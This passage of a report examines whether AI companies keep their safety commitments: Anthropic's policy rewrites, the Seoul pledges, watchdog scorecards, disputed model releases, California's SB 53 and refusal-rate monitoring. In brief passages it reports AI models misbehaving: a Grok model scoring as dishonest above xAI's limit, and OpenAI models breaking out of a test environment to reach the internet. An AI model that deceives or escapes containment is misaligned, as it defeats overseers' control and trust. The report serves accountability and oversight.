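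Karnofsky defended the change at length. He wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and that he saw no way to build the required defences in that time without something close to a pause, perhaps lasting years. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky also described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous abilities, because admitting to them would have been so damaging. He did not think Anthropic had given in. The pressure still seems to be his best argument, because a framework that punishes a company for an honest test result is a poor safety measure. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

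Critics mostly objected to what remained. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments and would now rely on arguments that seemed reasonable to Anthropic. Even so, thezvi thought it more honest to break the commitments officially than to break them silently later. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, say they reacted rather negatively at first but became more positive after studying the text. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse. They saw two new publications as improvements, a list of safety goals and a regular Risk Report that also covers some internal models. Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. The loss of the pause promise troubled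 them less than others, partly because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause and partly because an escape clause had always made the promise conditional.

In 2023 that clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception, in a footnote, to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Stein-Perlman quoted both passages at the time and thought the idea reasonable. In the changelog, Anthropic listed what it called the most notable changes and left this one out. The change made the pause promise much easier to escape sixteen months before Anthropic removed it, and received far less publicity than the removal.

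The changelogs also contain little about version 3.0 itself. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic gives it two sentences, calling it a comprehensive rewrite and linking to an explanation elsewhere. On the web page, Anthropic names the new publications but not the dropped promise, and it offers no redline for versions 2.0 or 3.0, the two largest rewrites. Outsiders therefore have to find what is missing themselves, though a redline of a complete rewrite might be unreadable. Williams and Freund noticed, for example, that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks without explaining why.

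Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, with a redline each time, but its two changelogs still differ. For version 3.1, the web page describes two clarifications, while the policy lists a third change, to how Anthropic uses internal feedback on Risk Reports. For version 3.3, both changelogs list a revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, "to better track the threat model of concern", but readers cannot tell whether the threshold went up or down. Anthropic has also loosened its rule on announcing changes. In May 2025 it promised to publish a new version before any change took effect, but the July 2026 text also allows publication on the day the change takes effect. This small difference removes any guarantee of advance notice, and no entry in the policy's changelog mentions it.

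### A second framework for the law

Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. The Midas Project objected, and its complaint is more awkward because Anthropic had supported the bill. As Gallagher describes the complaint, the new framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so the law enforces only Anthropic's vague promises and not its detailed ones.

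Anthropic explains that its own policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, while laws like SB 53 set specific thresholds. The California definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company could reasonably want a separate document to cover that wider range of risks, but the wider range doesn't explain why the compliance framework contains weaker promises. OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties and said that the Preparedness Framework included practices going beyond them (OpenAI, 2026).

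The choice of document matters because SB 53 regulates changes to the legal framework. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material modification, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, and each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

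The law came too late for the edits of 2024 and 2025. Its 30-day rule would have added little in Anthropic's case, because the company published its new insider footnote with a reason and explained in the March 2025 changelog why it had dropped the promise about ASL-4. The rule could have made a difference in the case Adler complained about, because OpenAI would have had to justify dropping the tests, though OpenAI would have made the first judgement about whether the change was material. Version 3.0 came after the law took effect, but Anthropic had already put its legal obligations in the other document, and it gave its reasons anyway.

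The duty to follow the framework would have mattered more in May 2025. If the ASL-3 security standard had been part of a legally binding framework, any failure to meet it before 14 May would have been a violation, and rewriting the footnote would not have changed that. The rule would not have covered the deletions from OpenAI's usage policy, Google's AI principles or Anthropic's commitments page, because none of those texts is a safety framework.

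## Checking promises against conduct, from Seoul to California law

Comparing versions of a policy page cannot reveal that a company failed to keep a commitment, so reviewers take the promise as written, decide what would count as keeping it, and look for evidence that the company did. The Seoul commitments are easier to check this way than most promises because they came with a deadline.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

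The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. The sixteen signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) had joined by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

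AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The company had to use the framework to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. It also promised to follow the framework and report publicly on how it was doing so, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.

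Some of these promises are easier to check than others. On 10 February, anyone could look for a company's published framework. Judging whether its thresholds were definite enough took some expertise, and most of the evidence on whether the company followed it was inside the company.

Under another clause, the signatories may change their approach, but they promised to be open about it and give their reasons in public updates. A company that weakens its framework without saying so therefore breaks its Seoul promise, even if the edit was sensible. If Steven Adler was right that OpenAI's April 2025 list of changes left out its reduced testing of fine-tuned models, OpenAI probably broke this promise.

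### Published, complete and adequate

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced the first results of its Seoul Tracker, which grades each company and judges whether it has kept every part of the promise. Ten of the original sixteen companies had not, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-. The group found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, but credited several for addressing biological weapons and cyberattacks.

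METR keeps an index without grades. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Six companies had published none. METR put IBM and Samsung in neither group because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covered AI running on devices. METR says that listing a document is not an endorsement.

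Meta and xAI are on METR's list of published frameworks, although both failed the Midas Project's test in February. This is partly because xAI published a fuller framework in August, after the test. Meta had published its framework by the deadline, but the Midas Project required more than publication. For instance, Meta had promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable", which leaves outsiders little to check.

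*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies a stricter test to the twelve published frameworks, and the results are still lower. The median score was about 18%, and the paper calculates that a company adopting the best practice of every competitor would reach 54%. One reason for the low scores was wording so vague that readers could not tell whether a company had kept its commitments, though a framework worded this way still counts as published.

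The number of published frameworks has probably changed since December 2025, but at least two companies still hadn't published a full safety framework by mid-2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called on Mistral AI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to do so. METR has meanwhile made its index, *Published company policies*, more useful for comparing versions. It lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4.

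### Disputed releases

Once a company has published a framework, the dispute shifts to whether particular models comply with it. Gallagher describes three such disputes, drawing on the Midas Project's own tracking, so the accounts of the companies' responses come from a critic.

xAI's first framework, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. In the fuller version six months later, it ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of dishonesty. Within a week it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. This looks like the clearest breach of the three, because the limit was a number and the model exceeded it. xAI might have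 had good reasons to exempt coding models, but it needed to write the exemption into the framework before the release. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. That met the limit by one point, though the score alone cannot show whether xAI had made the model more honest or only better at this test.

Google's case is harder to judge. It had committed to evaluating any update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Its Deep Think update of 12 February 2026 scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. That is a material increase by any ordinary meaning, but Google said its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a published summary of a model's abilities and tests. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running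 on this newer model.

But if Google carried out the additional safety evaluations it mentioned, it may have kept its promise, since the wording Gallagher quotes commits it to evaluating a model, not to publishing the results. The complaint would then rest on the looser Seoul promise of public transparency. Outsiders cannot determine whether Google kept its promise to evaluate without seeing the evaluations.

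OpenAI's case, also from February 2026, depended on the meaning of a sentence. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that under the Preparedness Framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

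OpenAI said in its defence that the framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods. Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both read the text and found no ambiguity. Even under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depended on an ability that the company said it had no robust way to measure. No outside body had the power to decide between the two readings before the release.

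### A complaint under California law

SB 53 could supply such a body because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 14 September 2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of at least three violations.

The accusation concerns the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with the law. OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier has its own safeguards. Nolan and Forlini found no tiers in the published reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

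OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cybersecurity. It said the newer document explains how its existing practices match legal requirements. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework does not cover loss of control. That gap matters because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet.

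The missing tiers are strong evidence because anyone can search the reports for them. They do not prove a violation, since OpenAI could have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. But its explanation is hard to reconcile with the framework, because a document that only described existing practices would not need the new set of tiers OpenAI chose to include. The Midas Project had complained that Anthropic's legal document was weaker than its voluntary one, whereas on loss of control OpenAI appears to have promised more in its legally binding document.

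California does not appear to have acted on the complaint by early December 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. They say the state is just beginning to implement the law and still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be.

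### Scoring whole companies

Individual cases overrepresent companies that people already watch closely, whereas a scorecard applies the same questions to every company. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the original text. Applying them to 16 companies required 480 judgements. Two of the researchers made each judgement separately and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

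The average score was about 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. They did best on marking AI-generated content, at 92.2%, but many earned those points only because they made no audio or image models.

A company could score zero in this study without breaking a commitment, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, and most of the commitments did not require publication. A company with excellent security and no public account of it would score zero. The yes-or-no scoring also misses cases where a company weakens a commitment without dropping it. Anthropic was the only company to get credit for a programme against insider threats, and it would presumably have kept that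 point after narrowing its definition of an insider in May 2025.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a broader question about how responsibly companies behave. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. The results for companies in both studies look very different:

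| Company | Wang and colleagues, to the end of 2024 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ |
| Google | 76.7% | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ |

The table does not show that the companies got worse, because Wang and colleagues gave a point for minimal documented effort, while the institute's reviewers graded against an absolute standard of good practice. Only five of the institute's indicators fall under voluntary commitments, including one on the Seoul promise and one on whether the company engaged with the institute's own survey.

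The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to stop unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold, some by making the pledge depend on competitors. Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's clause about rival releases fit that description. Google had written in its February 2025 framework that adopting the safeguards might depend on whether others did the same. The index combines these dropped commitments in one grade with judgements about research, staffing and military contracts, so a reader can't tell from the grade alone whether a company kept its word.

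### Changes in what models refuse

Companies can also change how they apply a policy without changing its text. Dai, Lurie and colleagues built AI Watchman to detect such changes from outside the companies (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and used the same version of each page throughout, so that later edits would not affect the results. Every two weeks, the system prompts OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models to repeat the pages and records which pages they refuse. It also runs the pages through OpenAI's separate moderation filter every week.

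Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, which confirmed OpenAI's public statement that GPT-5 refuses less. The system also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on one Israel-related topic rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20%, as Texas was passing a bill on abortion medication.

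Neither shift is good evidence of a new policy on its own. The rise for GPT-5 came from only two pages. Models also vary between runs. For 5.5% of the pages, GPT-4.1 repeated the text in some runs and refused in others, and that share is higher than its average refusal rate. Dai and colleagues therefore ran some prompts 100 times. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused the general page on abortion 88 times, and it refused a page on anti-abortion movements, which it had previously repeated, 75 times. They concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased but could only speculate about why. The rise on Israel is harder to explain as a company-wide decision, because GPT-5 and the moderation filter did not change. Researchers and journalists can best use the method to decide when to question OpenAI.

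### Whether scrutiny punishes clear promises

A "wall of shame" listing broken promises might teach companies to write vaguely, because a company can publicly miss a commitment only if the commitment is specific. xAI got into trouble over its 50% limit, and OpenAI over tiers it had defined itself.

Scorecards can counter this by giving low marks to companies that promise too little, and they appear to do so. Anthropic has made some of the most detailed promises and attracted much of the criticism for weakening them, yet it came first in both the Seoul Tracker and the Future of Life Institute's index, and second in the White House study. Mistral AI came last in the institute's index. This defence works less well for a plain list of violations, because a company without rules can never appear on it.

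Anthropic cited competition, not scrutiny by watchdogs, as its reason for dropping its pause promise. Gallagher also cites the policy writers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their frameworks once these became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate promises that reduced returns. Commercial pressure would explain such retreats even without a wall of shame.

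Karnofsky's point about the pressure on test results is harder to answer, because every outside critic ready to enforce a promise adds to that pressure. Monitors can reduce the problem a little by treating a change that a company explains in advance as less serious than a breach. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what evidence would show they were met, which would at least let a company that complies prove it. Neither step removes the temptation to find nothing, so the tests themselves also need independent review.

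### The Paris Call

Companies can avoid the problem altogether by signing promises with no date and no limit. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026, comes close. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it sets no shared risk limits and that the French group CeSIA complained it lacks teeth. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, but Google and Meta did not.

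In the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having mechanisms that can shut models down. They will also support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. The declaration sets no deadlines for these commitments.

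Outsiders could check the disclosures, but these would require little new reporting. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 companies in their study were already reporting their models' capabilities by the end of 2024. The shutdown mechanisms would be a more valuable commitment, but outsiders cannot see them. The Seoul commitments had a deadline, so The Midas Project could record Mistral AI's failure to meet them nine days after they fell due. The Paris commitments have no deadline, so nobody can identify a day on which Mistral will have failed to meet them.

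The text of a commitment also needs monitoring, because official copies can differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies in a list it describes as still open. The Dutch copy, published a day later, has nine countries and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch copy also calls for urgent results in "risk management and verification", while the Canadian copy has only risk management. This may be a late correction or a copying error, and neither page explains it.
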